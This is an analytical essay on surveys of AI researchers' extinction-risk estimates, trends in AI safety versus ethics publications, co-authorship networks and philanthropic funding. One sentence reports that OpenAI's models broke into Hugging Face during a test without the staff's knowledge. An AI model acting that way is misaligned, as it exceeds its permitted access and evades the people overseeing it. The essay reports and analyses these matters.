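AI Impacts' own data explain much of the puzzle. Its respondents also rated how much concern various scenarios deserve over the next thirty years. In 2024, 83% thought the spread of false information, such as deepfakes, deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 77% said the same of the manipulation of public opinion. Only 46% said so of powerful AI with the wrong goals, and 43% of a catastrophe caused by an AI whose makers had set its goals badly. These ratings are compatible with the respondents' 10% median, since someone can give a disaster a one-in-ten chance and still worry more about something that happens every day.

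By the expected-value reasoning common in AI safety, however, a 5% chance of extinction means 400 million expected deaths, far more than anyone expects from deepfakes. A researcher who believed that number and reasoned this way would put extinction first. Most researchers don't, and the surveys offer some clues as to why.

One possible explanation is that researchers don't see much to be done yet. AI Impacts showed some of them Stuart Russell's argument that with advanced AI "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". In 2023, 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, but they did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems. Distance in time may also matter, since the general version of the question sets no deadline, but it can't be the full explanation because the median answer was also 5% when the question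 covered only the next hundred years.

In 2023, 55% of the same researchers also said that concerns about future risks from AI were due "to a large extent" or "almost entirely" to misunderstandings of AI research. Someone can hold that opinion and still give extinction a 5% chance, but it would be an odd opinion for someone who considers 5% a reason for alarm. Most likely, many respondents use 5% to mean "improbable, but I can't rule it out" and have never used it to calculate expected harm.

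In 2024 most researchers gave extinction or something similar a chance of at least 5%, but few held the long-range position that this risk should come first. Support for more safety research rose from 49% in 2016 to 72% in 2024. But AI Impacts defines safety research as any work aimed mainly at reducing AI's risks, so someone worried only about biased hiring software could also support it. When AI Impacts asked researchers what speed of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic for humanity, 34% chose faster, 34% slower and 29% the current speed.

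### The dispute over AI Impacts' method

Critics object to the 5% and 10% figures for several reasons. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the 2023 survey and told Scientific American that its questions approached AI from the standpoint of existential risk. Others note that Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which paid for the survey, also support work on existential risk. O'Donovan and colleagues at UCL think the survey is "framed in ways that undermine the value of its findings", because it treats researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future and turns their uncertainty into a percentage.

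Grace answers many such complaints in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. Half of the respondents in 2023 saw questions about everyday dangers, such as misinformation and inequality, before any mention of extinction. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end. As for funders, she says that money for this kind of work was easy to find, and that AI Impacts paid respondents about $100,000 in total to attract people with no particular interest in the subject.

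Grace's best evidence that the safety community did not inflate the results comes from respondents who had given "a little" or "very little" thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Their median was still 5%. If worried activists had raised the overall median by filling in the survey in large numbers, the median should have been lower in this group, so that explanation is very unlikely.

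Dietterich's refusal points to a bias in the other direction, since sceptics who throw the invitation away are missing from the data. Grace's only evidence is a tiny informal poll, which suggested that perhaps 10% of non-respondents stayed away because of their opinions. She thinks even that is too high, and that the effect would be small anyway. Arithmetic supports her on the size of the effect. With a 15% response rate, 10% of non-respondents is about 8.5% of everyone invited. Among respondents, 58% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. Even if that 8.5% all thought the risk was zero, and everyone else resembled the respondents, about 53% of those invited would still say 5% or more, and the median would not change.

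AI Impacts also compares its survey's response rate with that of UCL's, a little unfairly. It gives 4% for UCL and 15% for itself, while O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6% for UCL. UCL counted everybody who started the form, whereas AI Impacts divided the number of surveys UCL finally analysed by the number of invitations. The completion rates are about 5% for UCL and 14% for AI Impacts in 2023, though AI Impacts' lead was smaller by December 2024.

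### What the number means

None of this shows that the researchers' estimates are accurate, and AI Impacts doesn't claim they are. Answers change a great deal with the wording of the question. In the 2024 round, respondents gave machines a 50% chance of being able to do every *task* better than humans by 2042, but every *occupation* only by 2098. An occupation is more or less a set of tasks, so the dates should be close, and nobody has fully explained the 56-year gap.

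The answers to the extinction questions show a similar oddity. In both 2022 and 2023, the median was 10% for the control version and 5% for the general version. But loss of control is only one of the ways in which AI could end humanity's power over its future, so the control version can't describe a more probable event. People often judge an event more likely when they're given a cause for it, because that makes it easier to imagine. The round-number effect also exaggerates the difference. In 2023, 51% of those who got the control version said 10% or more, against 47% for the general version, and a gap that small between samples of 661 and 1,321 people could be chance.

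In a 2023 Forecasting Research Institute report, Ezra Karger and colleagues found a far more extreme case, in which college graduates' estimates of the chance of extinction differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the question was asked. The lower estimates came from people who had first seen examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then had to answer in the form "1 in X".

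Grace doubts that AI researchers would do the same. She argues that a respondent who meant one in a million and felt obliged to give a whole number would presumably write 0% or 1%, and that people who have thought a lot about the subject give figures similar to or somewhat higher than those of other respondents. This is a fair answer to the claim that everyone who says 5% means a risk of practically zero. Her finding about people who had barely considered the matter is evidence that activists aren't behind the figure, but it also suggests that people choose 5% without much calculation.

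The UCL team is therefore right that these percentages tell us little about the probability of extinction. They are still decent evidence of what researchers are prepared to say, and Grace defends using them that way. People used to claim that nobody working in AI was worried, and thousands of answers show that this was false.

### Different experts, different medians

The results also depend on which experts are asked. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked specialists and superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events in other fields, about human extinction by 2100. In February 2026 leaders and prominent thinkers from the existential-risk and AI safety communities answered a survey at their own summit, and 59 of them let the organisers publish their answers.

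| Who answered | When | Median estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 88 superforecasters | 2022 | 0.38% (extinction by 2100) |
| AI experts in the same exercise | 2022 | 3% (extinction by 2100) |
| Authors at two machine-learning conferences | 2019 | 2% ("extremely bad" outcome) |
| Authors at six AI venues | December 2024 | 10% (extinction or similar, no time limit) |
| 59 leaders of the safety and existential-risk communities | February 2026 | 25% |

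The rows aren't strictly comparable because the questions differ, but wording alone probably doesn't explain a range from 0.38% to 25%. The people who work on AI risk are the most worried about it, perhaps because they understand it better or because people who are already worried choose the work.

A 2025 survey by Severin Field, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, has the same ambiguity. The 111 AI experts he surveyed fell into two groups, one that saw AI as a tool people can control and another that saw it as an agent they may not be able to control. Overall, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, one of the two ideas behind the standard argument for extinction risk. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such ideas. Field takes this to mean that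 better explanations might help, but it is equally possible that people who find the subject implausible don't read about it.

AI Impacts' survey probably under-represents researchers at the companies that build frontier AI, because it draws its sample from conferences where those companies publish less and less. This gap matters more now than when the series began, since some of the most prominent warnings of 2026 came from those companies.

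*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, published in June 2026, is a Delphi study, in which experts give anonymous ratings, read one another's reasons and then rate again. Its 272 participants, who included policy advisers and governance specialists as well as AI researchers, completed three rounds in late 2025. Participants judged that under business as usual, 18 of 24 risks each had a more than 10% chance of producing a catastrophe by 2030.

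That result sounds worse than anything AI Impacts has found because it rests on a broad definition of catastrophe, which included, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Hurricane Katrina alone did over $100 billion of damage, and a million deaths would be about one eight-thousandth of humanity. The experts' main worries included some of the safety community's concerns and others that the ethics community has raised for years. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that 26.8% of them put weapons and cyberattacks among their top three concerns, 23.5% the centralisation of power, 22.1% disinformation and 21.6% dangerous capabilities.

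The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel of experts, forecasters and members of the public, and checks their predictions as events unfold. In late spring 2026 it asked them how likely AI was to cause a disaster that killed at least a tenth of the world's population. Bloomberg considered the panel the best available attempt to answer whether AI will kill everyone. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek account of the Bloomberg article, reports the answer as "probably not", with odds that are still worryingly high.

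### How "10%" reached the public

The 10% figure in public debate comes from the 162 researchers who answered the control version of the question in the 2022 survey and gave a median of 10%. In March 2023, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the technology critics Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin wrote in the New York Times that half of more than 700 researchers had put the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment at 10% or more. The survey had more than 700 respondents, but most of them never saw that version, and those who got the general version gave a median of 5%. Because the versions were assigned at random, the 162 are a fair sample of the other respondents, but with so few people, the share who said 10% or more could easily be off by eight percentage points.

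Other figures lost their context in the same way. In April 2023, Fortune published *A.I. could lead to a ‘nuclear-level catastrophe’* (Bove, 2023), whose headline attributed the claim to "a third of researchers" and cited a Stanford report. The figure comes from a 2022 survey of people who publish in computational linguistics. Of 327 respondents, 36% agreed it was "plausible" that decisions made by AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Respondents could agree with this and still think such a catastrophe very unlikely.

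By the time Scher went on television, the general version had also reached 10%, so his number was right. His phrase "kills us all" was less accurate, because respondents had estimated the chance of extinction *or* a similarly permanent loss of power. AI Impacts says it doesn't know how they divided their estimates between the two. Some mentioned dangers other than extinction in their comments, and Grace suspects that the share for literal extinction may be low, so Scher's phrase could leave out the larger part of the estimate.

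In September 2026 Hinton told the BBC that 10% was "not an unreasonable estimate" of the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within ten years, though he added that "nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. The same month, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within ten years above 10%. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists his estimate with higher ones from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind (about 50%, with no date), and Marcus Williams of OpenAI (70% within three years, if nobody regulates or slows AI). These people know a great deal about AI, but they volunteered their figures during a public alarm, and the figures don't show what their colleagues think.

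NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* set Hinton's estimate beside the Delphi study and reported that more than 270 experts saw "a 10 per cent chance" of catastrophic harm within five years. It gave the definition of catastrophe, but it turned separate estimates for 18 risks, each above 10%, into a single 10% chance. A hurried reader would see 10 in both estimates and assume that Hinton and the study agree.

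In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), researchers put AI Impacts' question to 241 language models from 33 developers, and the models also typically answered about 10%. The researchers warn that these are not independent judgements, since the models' training text probably included the published surveys. A chatbot's estimate may therefore just repeat AI Impacts' result.

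### Researchers' views since the summer of 2026

All these surveys predate the events that caused the alarm. UCL did its fieldwork in mid-2024 and AI Impacts in December 2024. The Delphi panel finished in 2025, and even the Forecasting Research Institute's question went out in the spring. In late July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test and without the knowledge of the staff running it. The resignation and warnings from Anthropic followed in September. No survey of comparable size and quality seems to have polled researchers since, so nobody knows whether their views have changed as much as the press coverage has.

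The existing polls are small. Between 1 and 9 October 2026, the news site Cybernews surveyed 103 people who had published or contributed to AI papers. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that almost 40% wanted the most advanced development slowed. The survey of researchers that Sandle described in November, with more than half in favor of slowing or stopping, may be the same poll with those two answers added together. With 103 respondents, the margin of error is nearly ten percentage points, so the 40% can't be distinguished from the 34% who preferred slower progress in AI Impacts' last round, even ignoring the difference in wording. In the Cybernews poll, 30.4% found it very plausible that a self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, while 48.5% expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run.

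The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the chance that AI will cause extinction, or a comparable and permanent loss of human control, before 2050. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, three mathematics professors at Chalmers University of Technology gave the highest estimates, between 60% and 80%. Others thought the risk was low and the evidence for it very weak, and some declined to give a figure because, in their view, too little was known.

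## What do AI researchers publish, and with whom?

Papers are better evidence than survey answers of where researchers put their effort, and by this measure AI safety has grown very fast. *Whose Safety?*, by Silva and Oduro, counts the safety papers accepted at ten leading AI conferences. There were 34 in 2020, or 0.5% of all accepted papers, and 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4%. In 2025 safety also passed AI ethics, which had 6.0%. The sharpest rise came between 2023 and 2024, from 160 papers (1.5%) to 580 (4.0%).

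The number of AI ethics papers rose from 318 to 1,213, but the conferences nearly tripled in size over the same period, so ethics' share of papers stayed at roughly 5% to 7%. Across all six years, there were almost twice as many ethics papers as safety papers (4,226 against 2,182).

### Counting safety papers

Silva and Oduro used language models to sort 69,290 papers by their titles and abstracts alone. In the first stage, a cheap model put each paper into one of four classes: ethics, safety, reliability and explainability, or general machine learning. They instructed it to choose ethics or safety whenever it was unsure, because papers excluded at this stage would not be reconsidered. That left 8,374 papers. In the second stage, another version of the model, with much longer instructions, judged how central ethics or safety was to each paper. Silva and Oduro dropped the papers in which it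 was a side note, leaving 6,408.

Silva and Oduro defined safety narrowly, as work on misalignment, misuse, loss of control or catastrophe in highly capable systems, because AI companies use this definition to decide which risks they must act on. They counted a paper on making an ordinary image classifier more robust as reliability research rather than safety research.

They checked the labels by running samples through a model from a different family. The two models agreed 98% of the time in the first stage, on whether to keep a paper, and 85% of the time in the second, on whether safety or ethics was central to it. Much of the second-stage agreement could be due to chance, because about 77% of the papers passed that stage, and two models that each passed 77% of papers at random would agree about 65% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and is 0 for chance-level agreement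 and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.89 for the first stage but only 0.46 for the second. However, when one author read the 34 sampled papers on which the models disagreed about centrality, she sided with the study's own model on 29.

Errors of this size can't explain a thirteenfold rise in safety's share, but they could easily reverse safety's lead over ethics, which is 69 papers out of nearly 2,500. That lead also depends on how Silva and Oduro classified papers. They count most research into the inner workings of models as safety, even when it uses toy models. Without that group, safety would have had about 865 papers in 2025, far fewer than ethics. They also count privacy-preserving machine learning as ethics, and without privacy papers ethics would have had about 950. Safety's lead is more secure at the seven machine-learning and language conferences, where it had 1,255 papers and ethics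 had 836.

Silva and Oduro hold the present-harm position and don't claim to be neutral. Drawing on the work of the theorist Sylvia Wynter, they argue that Western thought mistakes the well-being of affluent white men for that of humanity. They set out three expectations and the results that would have contradicted them, and report that all three held. One was that researchers would treat racial harm as a matter of bias rather than safety. Only 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race, and none named Black communities.

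Part of this result follows from their definitions, which, as they acknowledge, classify most work on social bias as ethics. The wording of the papers, which they coded separately, is better evidence. Several papers found that toxicity filters and alignment training, which safety researchers themselves use, harmed people from racial minorities, especially speakers of African American English. The researchers who found this still described it as an ethics problem.

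### What the safety papers are about

Silva and Oduro gave every safety paper one main subject:

| Main subject | What such a paper typically does | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Works out what happens inside a model | 761 | 34.9% |
| Red-teaming | Attacks a model to find its faults | 422 | 19.3% |
| Alignment training | Trains a model to behave as its makers intend | 398 | 18.2% |
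| Adversarial robustness | Helps a model resist inputs designed to fool it | 127 | 5.8% |
| Safeguards | Adds filters and similar protections | 124 | 5.7% |
| Scalable oversight | Looks for ways to supervise AI on work that people struggle to check | 113 | 5.2% |
| Agent foundations | Develops the theory of goal-directed systems | 37 | 1.7% |
| Scheming and deception | Tests whether a model hides its aims | 14 | 0.6% |
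| Dangerous-capability evaluations | Measures whether a model could help with, say, a cyberattack | 11 | 0.5% |
| Control | Limits the damage an untrustworthy model can do | 2 | 0.1% |
| Biorisk | Studies AI's part in biological threats | 1 | under 0.1% |
| Everything else | | 172 | 7.9% |

The first three subjects account for 72% of the papers. The 28 papers on control, deception, dangerous capabilities and biorisk, which are much closer to what people fear when they warn of extinction, make up only 1.3%. This surprised Silva and Oduro, who had described safety as a community organised around catastrophe.

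The 1.3% figure underestimates all research on long-range risk. Scalable oversight and agent foundations both grew largely out of worries about systems more capable than people, and including them would bring the total to 178 papers, or about 8%. A researcher may also study a model's inner workings to detect deception, but her paper would still be counted under interpretability.

Much of the relevant work never reaches these conferences. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, point out that AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, and that researchers often discuss the newest results in preprints and on blogs such as LessWrong. To compare AI safety with AI ethics, they took all 1,770 of their ethics papers from two conferences, but they had to collect 1,397 of their 1,780 safety papers themselves, mainly from a list of 35 laboratories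 and from individual researchers. They left out blog posts, so the research most concerned with extinction is probably the hardest to count.

### Does a growing literature show growing belief?

AI Impacts surveyed researchers in October 2023 and December 2024, near the beginning and end of the sharpest rise in safety papers, so its surveys offer a way to test whether more safety papers mean more belief in long-range risk. The number of safety papers in 2024 was more than three and a half times the number in 2023, while the share of researchers who put the chance of extinction or something similar at 10% or more rose from about 47% to 51%. The people who answer surveys aren't necessarily the people who write safety papers, but a change of belief large enough to explain that growth should have raised the share by more.

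A more likely cause is the arrival of chatbots, which gave researchers something new to study. In 2020 more than half of safety papers were about understanding how models work. By 2025, as Silva and Oduro show, 60% were about attacking or constraining them. A doctoral student can find a prompt that makes a chatbot give bomb-making instructions, propose a defence and publish the result within a year, without having any opinion about superintelligence. Companies that sell chatbots also want to prevent such attacks, for commercial reasons.

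Agent foundations is the most theoretical of these subjects, and research on it didn't need a chatbot. Its share of safety papers fell from 17.6% in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025. Silva and Oduro write that it almost disappeared, but their percentages imply that the number of papers barely changed, from about 6 to about 8, while the field as a whole grew much larger.

The abstracts reveal little about why researchers did the work. Among safety papers, 37% of abstracts describe no harm, and only 11% mention harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% among ethics papers. The growth is good evidence that safety has become a respectable subject in machine learning, but we can infer little from it about how many researchers hold the long-range position.

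### Who writes with whom

Roytburg and Miller tested whether safety and ethics researchers write papers together, which would make the quarrel between their communities matter less for research. They searched 102,329 papers that twelve conferences published between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety keywords, such as "reward hacking", and 102 ethics keywords, such as "algorithmic bias". They then used a language model to remove papers mainly about something else, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

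Roytburg and Miller scored each paper by dividing the number of safety keywords by the number of all keywords found in it, so a paper with three safety keywords and one ethics keyword would score 0.75. They scored each author in the same way, using all of that author's papers. They then drew a network linking authors who had written a paper together, leaving out anyone with only one paper. They chose co-authorship over citations, which sociologists also use to measure consensus, because it is a clearer sign that two people have worked together.

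Their main measure is homophily, the share of ties that join people in the same field, and it came to 83.1%. Among the ties of safety researchers, 73.5% were with other safety researchers, and the figure for ethics researchers was 68.2%. (The overall figure is higher than both because a tie between the fields counts against each of them, but only once in the total.)

Whether 83.1% is high depends on how much mixing chance alone would produce. The network had 1,233 authors who had written only on safety (55.1%) and 1,003 who had written only on ethics (44.9%). If they had chosen co-authors without regard to field, the chance that the first author of a pair worked on safety and the second on ethics would be 0.551 × 0.449 = 0.247. The reverse would be equally likely, so 49% of ties would cross between the fields. The observed share was 16.9%, about a third of that.

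This is a real division, but the figure exaggerates it. An author's label comes from the same papers that create the ties, so two people who write everything together will always have the same label, whatever their attitude to the other field. Roytburg and Miller compared their network with versions in which they had shuffled the labels at random, but shuffling breaks the link between labels and ties only in those versions, so the real network still looks more divided beside them than it should. They also didn't compare safety and ethics with other neighbouring specialities, such as speech recognition and computer vision, whose researchers presumably don't write together often either. Just over half of the authors (2,328 of 4,564) had used keywords from both lists.

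The network is also weaker evidence about long-range risk than its labels suggest, because Roytburg and Miller define safety broadly. When Silva and Oduro reclassified the papers that the two studies share, they agreed with 81% of the ethics labels but only 27% of the safety labels. Most of the papers whose safety label they rejected were about reliability or general machine learning. Many of the "safety" researchers in the network are therefore engineers working on robustness, who may never have taken part in the dispute.

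### A few people in the middle

Roytburg and Miller also traced the shortest chain of co-authors between each safety researcher and each ethics researcher. The best-connected 1% of authors, about 46 people, were on 58.0% of these chains, and the best-connected 5% were on 88.1%. They conclude that contact between the fields depends on a few people.

However, with shuffled labels the figures were still 52.9% and 86.4%. A few prolific people link almost everybody in any network of this shape, so only a small part of the concentration is specific to safety and ethics. Roytburg and Miller's claim that the links are extremely fragile has a similar weakness. When they removed the 100 best-connected authors, the chains through the original top 1% disappeared, but the 100 included all 46 people in that top 1%. The same happened with shuffled labels.

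A result in the appendix to Roytburg and Miller's earlier preprint fits poorly with the idea that safety and ethics researchers form two closed camps. Within five steps, 23.6% of pairs of safety researchers could reach each other, compared with 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers. For pairs with one researcher from each field, the figure was 16.9%, which is below the 21.5% expected by chance but above the figure for pairs of ethics researchers. Ethics researchers are loosely connected in general, which partly explains their distance from safety researchers.

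The safety community is also divided between companies and universities. *What holds AI safety together?*, a preliminary analysis by social science doctoral students on LessWrong's sister site GreaterWrong, maps 200 safety papers from 2015 to 2025 that practitioners tend to regard as the canon. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind produced the most papers, but their researchers wrote mostly with colleagues, and elite universities were at the centre of the co-authorship network. Fewer than 10% of authors had more than one affiliation, but they made up over 60% of the quarter of authors who did most to connect the others. Commenters objected that 200 papers is a small sample, and one added that universities may look central because fellowship programmes borrow mentors from other institutions.

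### Computer scientists on their own

Co-authorship between disciplines matters more to the ethics community than to the safety community, because ethics research has always depended on sociologists, lawyers and philosophers. In *Societal AI Research Has Become Less Interdisciplinary*, Markus, Gilardi and Stetsenko (2025) analysed 101,919 AI papers posted to an online archive between 2014 and 2024. They inferred each author's discipline from earlier publications, and trained a classifier on about 1,000 hand-labelled sentences to recognise ethical or social concerns, including fairness, safety, misinformation and health care.

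Teams with social scientists or humanists still pay the most attention to such concerns. Markus and colleagues found that, on average, 20.9% of the sentences they examined in these teams' papers expressed a concern, compared with 7.8% for teams made up only of computer scientists and engineers. But the computer science and engineering teams' share of all such sentences in the archive rose from 49.0% in 2014 to 71.2% in 2024, while the share from teams with social scientists or humanists fell from 25.7% to 3.8%.

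Some of this decline may be less dramatic than it sounds. Social scientists often publish in journals that the archive doesn't cover, and someone who combines sociology with programming may count as a computer scientist because of where she has published. The category of social concern also includes medical imaging and machine translation, so the 71.2% is not a share of AI ethics. Markus and colleagues suggest other causes. Conferences now ask authors to consider the social effects of their work, and language models have made it easier for a computer scientist to take on an applied problem alone.

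The shift still affects the present-harm position, because computer scientists take up some of its concerns more readily than the rest. At NeurIPS and ICML, two of the largest machine-learning conferences, Silva and Oduro found that almost half of the ethics papers were about privacy, much of which engineers can treat as a mathematical problem. Work on governance, accountability and the participation of affected people appeared mostly at the specialist ethics conferences. The same selection seems to occur in safety research, where 94% of papers relied on automated metrics. Researchers can measure how often attacks on a chatbot succeed much more easily than they can estimate the chance that a future system will escape control, or judge whether a city should let an algorithm decide whom its police stop.

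## What do funders support, and how far does money decide the outcome?

Supporters of the long-range position have a large and growing advantage in private grants, and critics often attribute the position's rise to this money. It is harder to say whether the grants produced its influence, because the largest sums came after the position had already gained much of that influence.

### The sums behind each position

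Coefficient Giving, known as Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is the largest private funder of AI safety. Most of its money comes from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), Coefficient Giving committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and field-building (recruiting and training people and setting up organisations for them to work in). It expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. In August alone it committed as much as in all of the previous year.

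Grantees will probably spend much less than that total in 2026, because many grants last for years. Redwood Research, which studies how to limit the damage an untrustworthy AI could do, is due to receive more than $70 million over two years, and the research group Epoch AI is due to receive $68 million over three. Coefficient's largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. The total leaves out biosecurity, and Coefficient doesn't specify whether it includes grants for AI policy.

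Two other sources help with the rest of the picture. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* is a post on LessWrong whose author compiled a dataset of grants, papers and organisations up to June 2026. The commentator bradleclerc, in *Closing the Gap*, compares the funding of the safety and ethics communities. Their figures and the funders' announcements count very different things:

| Funder | Sum | What the figure counts |
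|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351 million in 2025; over $1 billion expected in 2026 | New commitments to technical safety, security and field-building |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | About $150 million since 2019 | Grants, mainly from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype |
| Humanity AI | $500 million over five years from October 2025 | Pledges by ten foundations, including Ford, MacArthur and Omidyar |
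| UK AI Security Institute | About $159 million | Mainly a £100 million start-up budget, which also pays for the institute's own staff and tests |
| ARIA, a British research agency | $74 million | One programme, Safeguarded AI |
| US National Science Foundation (NSF) | $20 million | One programme on safe machine learning |
| OpenAI Foundation | $25 billion, with no date | A promise made in October 2025 to spend on health and "AI resilience" |

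Humanity AI is the largest fund on the present-harm side. bradleclerc describes its $500 million as about four times what Open Philanthropy spends on AI safety in a year, but that sum is spread over five years. At $100 million a year, Humanity AI would give less than a third of what Coefficient committed in 2025, and about a tenth of what Coefficient expects to commit in 2026. Humanity AI's remit covers democracy, education, the humanities and culture, labour and the economy, and security, so some of its money will go to work that has little to do with discrimination or surveillance.

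Counting only big donors underestimates the support for AI ethics, because universities, government agencies and foundations have long funded it in smaller amounts that nobody has added up. DAIR, Timnit Gebru's institute, for example, started with $3.7 million.

Estimates of a single funder's giving can also differ widely. For 2024, *A Genealogy of AI Safety* credits Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient) with about $28 million for technical safety, bradleclerc estimates $50 million to $63 million, and Coefficient's own, broader total is $168 million. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* covers only Coefficient's public grants and gives no estimate for the rest. Adding several funders' totals together can count the same money twice, since roughly half the money of the Long-Term Future Fund, a smaller donor, comes from Coefficient.

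These differences matter for the Genealogy's claim that government money "quietly overtook philanthropy around 2023". The post's own figures for public bodies in Britain, Canada, the United States, Australia and the EU total $339 million over all years, less than Coefficient committed in 2025 alone. Some programmes also combine public and private money. Open Philanthropy helped pay for the NSF's programme on safe machine learning, and Amazon shared the cost of an earlier NSF programme on fairness in AI.

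Founders of AI companies could soon change the totals again. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and Coefficient Giving is planning for a wave of new donors, though it says nobody knows how much money will come or when. It already depends a little less on Moskovitz and Tuna. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports that Coefficient directed more than $200 million from other donors that year, across all its causes. None of these sums includes political spending by AI companies and their investors.

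### From a grant to a career

In *Field Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied how the AI safety community sustains itself. They treat it as an epistemic community, a network of people who share values and ways of producing knowledge, and examine how its members produce knowledge through web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. They open with an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence* and follows debates about AI online. She takes a job building language models and reads safety papers on the same forums in her spare time. Eventually she realises that the community that influenced her big decisions is also changing how companies, journalists and politicians think about AI.

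Donors pay for nearly every stage of a career in AI safety. *The Case for AI Safety Capacity-Building Work*, by a Coefficient staff member, lists university groups, the course provider BlueDot Impact, the careers adviser 80,000 Hours and MATS among the projects Coefficient has funded. MATS pairs trainees with experienced safety researchers for several months. A trainee who does well may then join a research organisation that depends on the same donor.

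In *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, Campos and Schiff explain why the funders built so much themselves. When they started, no university offered a degree in the subject, and applicants had no established credentials for funders to judge them by. So Open Philanthropy and others backed people with unusual backgrounds and paid for forums where they could share research without formal peer review.

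This lets the funders act quickly. A typical grant at Coefficient now needs the approval of only one person besides the investigator who recommends it. When the Fields Medalist Jacob Tsimerman wanted to start an institute to bring top mathematicians into AI safety, Coefficient approved an initial $10 million 12 days after their first conversation. Few public research councils could move that fast, and a field that wants to be taken seriously gains a lot from people like Tsimerman.

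The way funders built the field may have weakened the checks on its results. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that by building their own institutions, researchers worried about existential risk may have lost some of academia's strengths along with its drawbacks. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) reports a small pilot in which none of ten alignment papers cited a replication, an outside audit or an outside team's attempt to break the central claim. One person coded the papers, and there was no comparison group, so the pilot can't show that the funders' approach caused the lack of checks.

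Prizes, unlike training, draw in people who may never join the community. In 2022 the Future Fund, the charity of the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried, offered prizes of between $15,000 and $1.5 million for work that bore on its basic assumptions about AI. This invited people to tell the funder it was wrong, but it also got outsiders to work on the funder's question. After Bankman-Fried's exchange, FTX, went bankrupt, Beckstead added a note to *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize* that the prizes would very probably never be paid.

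Funders can also pay for the time of researchers who don't share their outlook. Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, interviewed Ahmed, who said that the Future Fund sometimes paid for computer science professors to skip a semester's teaching and do research. To some of them it was just "a grant that I got from somewhere". Ahmed considers it a problem that they didn't look into the ideological project behind the money. But it also suggests that a donor can get a paper written without changing its author's views. That fits the surge in safety papers after 2023, which far outpaced any change in researchers' beliefs.

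Ahmed and colleagues deliberately leave out other communities, including AI ethics. Ethics researchers also have fellowships, conferences and sympathetic foundations, and without a comparison the study can't show whether the safety community's methods are unusually effective or just unusually well funded. A description of the community also can't show what its members would have believed without the grants, and some students join a campus group because they are already worried about AI.

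Funding categories may also influence which questions researchers don't study. In an essay, bradleclerc imagines someone who wants to use interpretability tools to study how a language model encodes racial bias. The proposal would fit neither the 21 research directions for which Open Philanthropy invited applications in 2025 nor Humanity AI's five areas. bradleclerc gives no example of a real researcher whom both sides turned down, but it is plausible that people don't write applications they expect to fail.

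### Fellows in government

The most disputed use of funding for work on long-range AI risk is to pay for staff in government. In October 2023, Politico's Brendan Bordelon reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks, through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Critics feared that the fellows would draw lawmakers' attention to remote catastrophes and to rules, such as licences for advanced models, that might suit the leading companies. Open Philanthropy had personal ties to one of those companies, Anthropic. Moskovitz had invested in it, and Holden Karnofsky, who had run Open Philanthropy's AI work, was married to an Anthropic co-founder.

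Horizon says that it doesn't advocate policies, and that the host offices choose their fellows and direct their work. Open Philanthropy has said it supports such fellowships because the government needs people who understand new technology. These are good answers to the charge that a donor gives the fellows orders, but weaker answers to the charge that it selects them. If many of the applicants have come through courses and groups that the donor also pays for, it has no need to give orders. Still, an office that interviews several candidates and picks one has made its own choice, and scientific societies have sent fellows to Congress since the 1970s.

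In Hendrix's podcast, Jacob Metcalf of the research institute Data & Society said that effective altruist and longtermist nonprofits spend $10 million a year on congressional fellowships. He asked how many other views would be heard if that money were spread more widely. He didn't give a source for the figure. If it's right, it equals about 1% of what Coefficient expects to commit in 2026, so even a modest effect on legislation would make the fellowships very good value for their funders. Researchers could test for an effect by comparing the bills and hearings of congressional offices that had a fellow with those of similar offices that didn't, but nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

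### Which came first?

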